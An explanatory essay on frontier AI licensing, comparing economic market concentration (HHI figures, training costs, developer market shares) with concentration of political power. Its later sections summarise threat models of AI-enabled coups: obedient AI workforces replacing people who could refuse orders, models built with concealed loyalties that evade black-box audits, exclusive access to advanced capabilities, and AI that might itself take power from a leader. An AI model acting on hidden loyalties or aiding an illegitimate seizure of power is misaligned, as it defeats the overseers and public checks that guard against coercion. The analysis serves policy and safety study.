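# Market concentration and the concentration of political power through frontier AI: what licensing does to each

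## The two worries and the terms needed to tell them apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations train such models, and this worries people for two reasons. The economic worry is that a handful of sellers could charge high prices, let quality slip and have little reason to innovate. The political worry is that whoever controls the strongest models, in a company or in a government, could coerce other people and answer to no one. Licensing requires an organisation to get permission from an authority before it develops, uses or releases a covered AI model. It comes up in discussions of both worries, sometimes as a remedy and sometimes as a cause.

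The modern debate about licensing dates from 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, such as whether it can copy itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check that it met the standards.

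Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, answered Altman in the Brookings essay *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He made two objections that are easy to read as one. The first concerns prices and entry. Wheeler called a licence "an act of exclusion" because the law bars everyone without one, and he argued that the holders therefore face fewer rivals, innovate less and grow richer. The second concerns who ends up in control. In his account, the FCC's licences to use the radio spectrum gave their holders economic power, which led to political power that they used for their own benefit.

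The two claims need different evidence. A licence might raise the price of AI services by a tenth without giving anyone power over a court or an election. An official might also use the same licence to pressure companies into serving a political purpose while prices stayed the same. A linking premise is the extra claim needed to get from a conclusion about markets to one about political power, or the reverse. Wheeler argues from the economic claim to the political one, so he needs the premise that economic power turns into political power. He supports it with his experience with the airwaves, though he admits the comparison is imperfect. AI models are not scarce in the way radio frequencies are, because anyone can download an open-source model.

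Others had raised parts of this at the hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also favoured a licence, modelled on US drug regulation, that would require developers to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. But he warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of those it regulates, and of burdens so heavy that they "keep out the little players". Altman also warned of burdens that his company could carry but a smaller one could not. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

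Microsoft soon published a blueprint for licensing "highly capable" models, and Axios reported that smaller companies and researchers feared they could not afford to comply with such a regime. Senator Josh Hawley, who was working on a licensing framework, told Axios that he wanted a light licence for that reason, and said AI could bring a "huge transfer of power" to the biggest corporations. Support for regulation in Washington later weakened, as the think tank CSIS described in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licensing returned as a bill on 3 December 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress has not passed the bill.

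### Frontier AI and the market for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. A licensing statute needs a firmer definition, because the definition determines who needs a licence. Altman told the senators that the easiest approach would be to set a threshold for compute, the computing power that goes into a model, and that the threshold could move as algorithms improve. He preferred a definition based on capabilities, such as the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, or to help create new biological agents. Microsoft proposed compute as a stopgap, but experts told Axios that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

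Market concentration is the degree to which a few sellers account for most sales in a defined market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all sellers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the share of one seller, s₂ that of another, and so on through all n sellers. In an invented example, four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum, while a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large sellers more weight than small ones, so the index can differ between markets with the same number of companies. Four equal sellers would score 2,500, compared with 3,000 for the four unequal ones in the example.

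The result depends on how the market is defined. An economist who counts only the strongest models that businesses can rent will get a higher figure than one who also counts the smaller models that people can download for free.

Concentration is a sign of market power, which is a seller's ability to hold prices above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing its customers. But a company with 90% of sales may still have to keep its prices low if its customers can switch quickly or a newcomer could easily enter the market. Market power often depends on how high the entry barriers are, meaning the costs or rules that newcomers must bear and that keep some of them out. A licence that takes money or time to get is such a barrier. Its height depends on what the authority requires and whether it rations licences. An authority has to ration spectrum licences because two broadcasters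 using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, but it can give a safety licence to every developer that meets the standard.

### Concentration of political power

Political power is concentrated when a few people can coerce others, or decide matters for a society, without effective checks.

One is the ability to coerce: to make people act against their will by threatening or doing them harm that they cannot readily avoid. An overcharged customer can at least stop buying, whereas someone who faces an armed force or a secret police cannot opt out. Deciding matters for a whole society belongs here too, because the decision binds people who never agreed to it. (How control of an AI model could give anyone such an ability is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

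The other mark is freedom from effective checks. A check is effective when somebody outside the small group can find out what the group is doing and can then stop it or undo it. Police officers coerce people every day, and most societies accept this because courts can free the prisoner, reporters can write about the arrest and voters can remove the minister. A formal check may be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman. Within days he was back and, according to Smith (2024) in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, five of the board's six members were gone. Smith took the episode as a sign of the limits of self-regulation.

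The leaders of a frontier developer could hold this kind of power if no board, court or regulator could stop them. So could a head of government who controlled the strongest models, or lower-ranking officials, including staff of the licensor (the authority that grants, conditions, refuses or withdraws a licence). A company and a government could also hold it together. The company would supply the capability and the government the legal force, and each would have a reason to shield the other from scrutiny.

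None of these people needs to sell anything. A developer might keep its best model for its own staff, or an intelligence agency might train one in secret. Either would then have exclusive access, meaning that a few people use an AI capability while everyone else lacks a comparable one. The HHI is calculated only from sales, so it would not reflect this access. Ten developers with equal shares give an HHI of 1,000, and it would still be 1,000 if one official could order all ten to serve a single faction. A monopoly gives an HHI of 10,000 even if the courts and legislature keep the monopolist under control.

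| | Market concentration and market power | Concentration of political power |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Customers who pay more or get worse products; companies that cannot enter | Anyone whom the holders can coerce or shut out of public decisions, customer or not |
| What is measured | Market shares and the HHI, prices against costs, ease of entry | No single index: who has which capabilities, who can stop them, who would find out |
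| Which body of law deals with it | Competition (antitrust) law, including merger control | Mainly constitutional, administrative and election law, and the law on the use of force |
| What would count as a cure | Enough rivals, or rules that hold prices and quality near the competitive level | Checks that work against whoever holds the capability, or an end to the exclusive access that makes coercion possible |

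A remedy for one worry may do nothing about the other. A price cap, for example, would help customers but leave the company's leaders as unaccountable as before.

Remedies can even conflict, as one exchange at the 2023 hearing suggests. Senator Cory Booker asked Altman and Marcus whether corporate concentration in AI worried them. Altman replied, in Hendrix's transcript, that having few companies at the leading edge had some benefit because the public would have fewer to watch carefully, though there had to be enough to give consumers a choice. His argument about oversight favours fewer developers than his argument about choice. Marcus, who had himself called for a licence, did not mention prices. He feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a small number of companies shape what people believe.

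Economists have begun to treat the two subjects as separate but connected. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a paper on the market for the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots, examines costs, economies of scale and the risk that one seller takes the whole market. It then discusses how market concentration "could translate into unprecedented accumulation of power". This link between market concentration and power is a premise that needs its own argument.

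### The forms of licensing

Writers use "licensing" for arrangements of very different strength. Smith, for example, describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. A narrower use, which separates permission from notice, is clearer. A rule requires permission if the developer can't proceed until the authority approves. It requires only notice if the developer can proceed after informing the authority, even if the authority doesn't reply.

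Registration by itself only requires a developer to give notice. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would have set up a public federal registry of large frontier developers and required them to disclose their ultimate owners, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, also describes a duty to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Ignoring such duties can be costly, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

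A developer licence is granted to the organisation. Altman's proposal, in which an agency could take the licence away, comes close to this form. A licensed organisation can move on to new models without asking again, unless the licence conditions require it to. If the authority withdraws the licence, all the organisation's covered work must stop.

Approval of each model is also a permission, and the authority can require it before training begins, before the developer's own staff use the finished model, or before release to customers. Smith adds an earlier stage, licensing the large clusters of specialised chips used for training. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model there and another licence to deploy it. A single licence could also cover every stage, or a deployment licence could include conditions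 on how the developer trained the model.

Smith points out that a rule that begins at deployment does nothing to stop a rival state from stealing a model from a badly secured cluster during training. It also does not limit exclusive access, because the developer can use the model internally for as long as it likes. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

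Some proposals sit between a notice and a permission:

- The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), analysed a framework that makes developers submit each model, before release, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. Silence means yes, so this is a notice with a waiting period.
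- Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before they reach the market, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A duty to take part in tests becomes a permission only if the department may then withhold its consent.
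- A power to block lets the government stop a model that it judges dangerous, and Hashim and colleagues find one in the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act alike. Without a separate approval rule the developer may proceed until somebody objects, so the burden of acting falls on the government.

It also matters who needs the licence. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the independent organisations that verify developers' work, but that provision would not require the developers themselves to have a licence.

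An arrangement can also be voluntary in law but work as a permission requirement in practice, which makes it de facto licensing. Applying the test of silence then requires considering what a developer can expect if it goes ahead without an answer, beyond what the legal text says. This question already arises for the pre-release review of frontier models that the White House set up in 2026. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) calls that review both voluntary and unpredictable.

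## How the market for frontier AI concentrates, and how concentrated it is

Few organisations could afford to sell frontier AI even if no country required a licence. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (November 2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why the costs of the business favour a few sellers and may come to favour even fewer. Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) that these costs matter less than they seem to. Both works describe fierce competition among developers at the time of writing, but they disagree about whether it will last.

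### What favours a small number of sellers

The market for frontier AI tends to concentrate mainly because of the cost of training. A developer spends a large sum on pre-training, the computation that produces a general-purpose model, and a smaller sum on fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use. It also pays for inference, the computation behind each answer. Pre-training costs the same whether the model answers a thousand questions or a trillion. If F is this fixed cost, c the cost of one answer and q the number of answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

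Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. A developer that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents, and one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of two cents. At a price of five cents the bigger seller makes money and the smaller one loses six cents on every answer. Economists call this an economy of scale. The fixed cost has also been rising: Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computation that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and another that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled each year. (A licence that costs money to get would add to F, as a later section explains.)

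Frontier AI also has economies of scope. The same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the training cost over customers in many industries. A company that trains a model for lawyers has to recover that cost from lawyers alone.

A newcomer with enough money still needs chips and researchers. According to the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training, and three cloud companies had 74% of the global cloud market. Some of these suppliers, such as Google, also sell their own models. Experienced researchers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful and their colleagues are good, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

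User data might give popular models another advantage, though the effect looks weak. A developer can train on its users' conversations, improve its model and so attract more users. Some digital platforms came to dominate their markets this way, but Korinek and Vipra write that such data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. ChatGPT's users also gain almost nothing directly when another person joins, whereas a social network is worthless without other members.

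Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data nearly irrelevant. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on how well engineers design the practice problems. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could matter again for work such as an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching people.

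Cloud companies' investments in AI developers could concentrate the market further. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could deny computing power to its partner's rivals, or squeeze the partner once the cloud company has a competing model of its own. A cloud company could also absorb a competitor without formally buying it. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a deal worth $650 million. But closer ties can lower prices, because a combined company adds one profit margin instead of two.

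Investment does not always bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A partner without votes may still have influence if it also supplies the chips.

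### The test for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want more cheaply than several firms could. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition is that, however two firms divide the output between them,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂.

Under the simple cost function from above, C(q) = F + cq, one firm pays F + cQ to produce the total output Q, while two firms together pay 2F + cQ because each has to train its own model. One firm is therefore always cheaper, by exactly F. The same is true of any product with a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit, including many that several companies sell. The practical questions are how large F is relative to other costs and to revenue, and whether such a simple function describes the industry at all.

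Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training a model, F, is small compared with the cost of serving its users. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and a rough estimate of $5 billion for answering all of ChatGPT's users. On those numbers, one firm would spend $6 billion, and two firms splitting the same users would spend $7 billion in total, about a sixth more. OpenAI alone expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so the cost of training would hardly keep a serious rival out.

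But the cost of a single training run is too low a figure for F, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to train repeatedly and pay for failed experiments. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), estimates that each dollar spent on developing models in 2026 brought in $1.70 of revenue across the industry. On Goldstein and Salib's numbers, the figure is $13. Menlo's ratio covers an industry's yearly spending and theirs covers one company's single model, but a newcomer would face something closer to the yearly bill.

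Korinek and Vipra make a strong case that the cost of keeping up limits how many frontier developers the market can support. If customers together pay G more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend F to keep up, then at most G/F developers can break even. If F triples, that maximum falls unless G at least triples too. Korinek and Vipra left open whether F or G would grow faster.

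*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including training, and that by the June quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. The investor-research firm Sacra reports that this fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Revenue has therefore grown faster than these costs at one very successful company. That does not prove that the market has room for more developers, since some of the revenue may have come at competitors' expense.

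The cost function also leaves out two things that help smaller sellers. First, it assumes that each further answer costs the same, but a developer that outgrows its data centres has to pay more. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter slip mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A rival could then serve the extra customers more cheaply if it had spare chips, but not if it had to bid for the same ones. Second, serving customers is expensive in any case. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, at about 44%. The larger the cost per answer, c, the less it helps to spread the fixed cost, F, over more answers.

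The function also treats all models as the same product, but customers don't. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI. Businesses with two suppliers may want different things from each, and they can move work between them.

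### Followers and runaway leaders

For a given model at a given moment, then, one seller would probably be cheaper than two. Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that this advantage doesn't last long. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Making a model slightly better also takes far more compute, so a slightly worse one is far cheaper to train.

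Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, and let anyone download it. Critics replied that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat what DeepSeek did. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a leading developer can charge a high price only for what no free model can yet do, and only for some months.

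Korinek and Vipra's best argument is that the leading developer may progress faster than its competitors, because it can use its better model to write code and do research for the next one. The gap then grows unless further progress becomes much harder. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could offer only modest evidence, such as Google's statement that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. By October 2026 a developer was planning its business around this kind of feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

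The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. The faster models improve, the worse a follower six months behind is as a substitute for the leader. The follower could therefore lose its customers even if Goldstein and Salib's halving rule held exactly. It would also face a leader that keeps its best model from most buyers. The OECD gives the example of the Mythos models, which Anthropic released only to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, and notes that such early partnerships can create an unfair advantage.

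So far no developer has pulled far ahead of the others. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. AI may not yet speed up AI research enough to protect a lead, or it may be speeding up research at several developers by about the same amount.

### What the measurements show

The OECD has tried to measure how often the lead changes. For each month and level of quality, its economists identify the cheapest language model available to customers through the cloud. They call this set of models the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers with a model on it rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically keeps its place for only a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47.

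This frontier is broader than frontier AI as defined here, because a less capable model can be on it if it is cheap enough. Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies at the most capable end, and the OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic. The rapid turnover is better evidence of competition than the count of eight, because it gives customers an alternative within months.

Prices have fallen. The OECD's quality-adjusted index dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. On Ramp, the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in the latest month Kharazian reports.

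Still, lower prices do not rule out market power, because costs have fallen too. If the cost of serving customers had halved every eight months, as training costs do in Goldstein and Salib's account, it would have dropped by about 90% over the OECD's 27 months. Profit margins would then have widened even as prices fell sharply. Cheap tokens may not make the service cheap either, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use many more tokens.

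Some of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib note that DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the best-known Chinese suppliers, release models that would have been among the best in the world about six months earlier. No developer can charge much for a model that any hosting company may offer. Menlo Ventures found that open models of all origins made up 19% of business usage in 2026, up from 11% a year before, but only 4% of spending. This implies that businesses paid less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open models as for closed ones.

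Most businesses still paid the higher price. In October, 69.5% of spending on Ramp went to the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Open models seem to hold down prices for work they can already do, but they do so much less for the work that brings in most of the revenue.

### The index under different market definitions

Menlo Ventures also estimates how business spending on model application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's own software use a model, divides among developers. In 2025, Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. A year later they had 55%, 31% and 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers. Its estimates of total business spending on generative AI also differ between reports. Menlo Ventures (2025) put that year's total at $37 billion, but its 2026 report gives $33 billion for 2025.

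For 2026, the squares of the three shares add up to 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067. The remaining 5% adds almost nothing if many tiny sellers share it and 25 points if one seller holds it all, so the HHI is between 4,067 and 4,092. The same calculation for 2025 gives 2,770 to 2,914.

The US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Their 2023 Merger Guidelines lowered the threshold to that level from 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect. The HHI for business spending on APIs is more than twice the 1,800 threshold.

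Another survey has a different leader but supports the same conclusion. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed chief information officers at 100 of the world's largest companies about their spending. According to The Decoder, the officers expected 53% of it to go to OpenAI in 2026 and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, which gives an HHI of about 3,500.

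The figure is lower under other definitions of the market. In August 2026, 162 businesses told VentureBeat which platform they mainly used to build AI agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic, the clear leader in Menlo's data, only 11% (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If no other platform was bigger than Anthropic's, the HHI was between about 1,770 and 2,120. The survey weights all businesses equally, whereas Menlo's data measure spending.

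| Market | Shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770–2,914 |
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55, 31, 9 | 4,067–4,092 |
| Model spending at 100 large companies, expected for 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 53, 18, 18 | 3,457–3,578 |
| Main platform for AI agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 33, 24, 11 | 1,773–2,118 |
| Business usage with open models included, 2026 (calculated from Menlo Ventures) | 46, 26, 8, open models 19 | about 2,900–3,260 |
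| Spending on generative AI, end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft separate (Korinek and Vipra) | 39, 30, 7 | 2,470–3,046 |
| The same, OpenAI and Microsoft as one seller | 69, 7 | 4,810–5,386 |

The usage row is based on the assumption that the closed models divide their 81% of usage in the same proportions as they divide spending. The last two rows show how much ownership ties can affect the index. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models in 2023, and treating the two companies as one seller adds 2,340 points.

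Data on each chat service's share of all users are missing, but ChatGPT's user count allows a rough test. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in early 2026. A seller with a share above 42.4% pushes the HHI over 1,800 on its own, because 42.4² is about 1,800. The HHI could therefore fall below 1,800 only if ChatGPT were one of many services with more than 2.1 billion weekly users in total, counting a person once for each service. Whether the total is that high may depend on whether it includes the assistants inside search engines and messaging apps.

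The OECD warns that data on market shares is hard to get for a worldwide market that includes open-weight models, but we can still calculate a limit. Suppose Menlo's API market makes up a fraction f of this wider market, and many tiny sellers share the rest. Each share in Menlo's data is then multiplied by f, and the HHI by f². The 2026 HHI of 4,067 falls below the 1,800 threshold once f is under about 0.67. So the market would no longer count as highly concentrated if just over a third of the business went to small hosts of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It might still count as highly concentrated if a few large cloud companies did most of the hosting.

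### What an antitrust authority could conclude

An authority could use these figures to decide which mergers to examine closely. PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines* reports that, under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger between competitors to be illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The companies may then offer evidence that their merger would do no harm. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which equals 2ab. On Menlo's 2026 shares, Anthropic would trigger the presumption by buying a rival with just 1% of the market, since 2 × 55 × 1 = 110. Google could buy a rival with 5% and stay below the limit, since 2 × 9 × 5 = 90.

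Without a merger, the authority could conclude much less. American law does not forbid concentrated markets, and a high HHI doesn't prove that any firm has market power. On Menlo's figures, the index rose about 1,300 points in one year, while Google lost over half its share and prices kept falling. The same HHI would be more worrying in a stable market.

Pricing decisions are more useful evidence. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for large customers that use up the tokens they bought. A seller with no market power could not do that for long. OpenAI responded by offering more flexible terms, so Anthropic's power has limits. Its customers may also be able to push back, because 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on the two companies.

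Profits are harder to interpret. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the June quarter of 2026, according to Lorica. Competition may be keeping its prices close to cost, or Anthropic may be charging well above the cost of serving its customers and spending the difference on training in the hope of gaining a lasting lead.

To find out which is true, an authority would need the companies' own records showing what each answer costs to produce, how many customers left after a price rise, and what the cloud companies' contracts allow. It can demand such documents. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and asked the companies for information about them.

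## How control of frontier AI could become coercive or unaccountable power

The argument that frontier AI could concentrate political power starts from leaders' dependence on other people. A president who wants to jail an opponent needs police officers to make the arrest, clerks to file the papers and guards to lock the cell, and any of them may refuse. A president who could give this work to AI systems could jail the opponent even if they all refused.

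Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They use "coup" to mean a small group seizing power over a state. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of government weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until none of them can stop him. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

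### The people a ruler needs

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands": soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is an imperfect check on coups. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small faction can therefore succeed if the other soldiers wrongly believe that everyone else supports it. The same theory explains why military coups are rare in established democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues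 to be loyal too, so a general who plans a coup can't count on anyone to follow.

The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose that a plot needs n people, and that each of them independently has a chance p of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each helper has a 2% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 100 helpers stays secret 13% of the time, and one with 10 helpers 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real people don't decide independently, since one refusal often encourages another. AI that does the helpers' work reduces the number of people who could expose the plot. A thousand copies of one model don't provide a thousand independent chances of refusal, because they share the same training and will mostly respond alike. This similarity could also work against the plotter, because nearly every copy will refuse if the developer has trained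 the model to refuse such orders.

Refusal to cooperate also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. A general strike puts pressure on a government only if the country needs the strikers' work. If AI systems could do that work, the government could wait out the strike.

Forethought names three risk factors, each of which weakens a different check.

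| Risk factor | Who could hold the power | Which check fails | What must be true of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders | Heads of government, military commanders, chief executives | Soldiers, officials and employees who could refuse an order or report it | AI can replace those people, and it obeys the leader even against the law |
| Concealed loyalties | Mainly a developer's leaders; possibly an official, an employee or a foreign state | The buyer's vetting, and the official chain of command | A model can serve a hidden master and still pass its tests |
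| Exclusive access to decisive capabilities | A developer's executives or senior officials | Opponents, courts and journalists who could otherwise keep up | AI far surpasses human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research, and rivals can't soon match it |

All three scenarios assume AI much more capable than the models of early 2025, when Forethought published its report. Loyal AI workforces and AI systems with concealed loyalties become dangerous only once governments or armies rely on AI. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI might be dangerous before then.

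### Obedient workforces

A leader who wants obedient AI will often have a respectable reason. The US president commands the armed forces, for example, and today's drones don't check whether their orders are legal, because that is their human operators' job. If AI replaced those operators and still had to obey orders, the military would lose this check without anyone having voted to remove it. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that such an army would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text rules it out.

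A better rule is hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A military system that then obeys the president may help a coup, but generals may not trust a system that relies on its own interpretation of the law enough to use it. A war would leave even less time to settle such questions, which is why Forethought expects the worst mistakes in a crisis.

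Obedient AI could be dangerous in civil government even without weapons. Governments leave many of their legal powers partly unused because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could fully use those powers, but only against opponents. The work would no longer depend on officials who might delay it, resign or talk to a reporter.

This argument assumes AI that is very capable and very obedient, but developers can try to make it less obedient. Anthropic tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. An absolute rule forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control. In other cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them.

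The weakness of this safeguard is that a company wrote it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, points out that people normally reserve this kind of conscientious objection for soldiers, doctors and others with real moral commitments. A Lawfare commentary raises the question of where the power to grant constitutional authority comes from. Whoever controls a model's training can change what it refuses to do, a power generals don't have over soldiers' consciences. The safeguard therefore works best against customers and worst against the developer's own leaders, or a government that can pressure them.

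AI may also turn out to be less obedient than its owner believes. Forethought replies that this would not prevent a coup. The AI's unreliability would deter only a leader who knew about it. A leader who wrongly trusted the AI might still use it to seize power, and might later lose that power to the AI.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) reports that AI models now run on classified US networks and increasingly have authorised access to sensitive documents. This is not the form of deployment that the argument requires, because an analyst who uses such a model can still refuse an order. The danger grows as fewer human decisions are needed to carry out a leader's order.

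### Concealed loyalties

A model has a concealed loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually serves someone else. Forethought considers a developer's leaders the most likely source of such loyalties, because they control how the company trains its models. The institution's formal chain of command could look sound, and its officers could give lawful orders, while its AI systems served an outsider.

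Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups with the weapons they make. Davidson answered that manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and soldiers are loyal to the law. He added that an army buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. A developer whose models designed and operated most of a country's weapons would face neither obstacle. A government could preserve the second obstacle by buying from several developers, provided they didn't all build on the same model. The number of developers matters here because they can check one another's work, regardless of what they charge.

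In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a concealed loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier as AI took over the work of the engineers who might notice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models deliberately built with such loyalties and found that questioning them from outside seldom exposed the loyalty, while checks of the training data reliably found signs of tampering. Auditors are therefore more likely to detect a concealed loyalty if they can see how the developer trained the model.

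### Exclusive access and the objection from diffusion

A few people can gain exclusive access to the strongest AI models in two ways. One developer may pull ahead of the others, or a few people inside the leading developer may keep its best model to themselves. Today a company has to let many researchers use its strongest models because the researchers need them for their work. If AI did the research, the executives could shut the researchers out. They could also cite security or productivity to justify special access for themselves.

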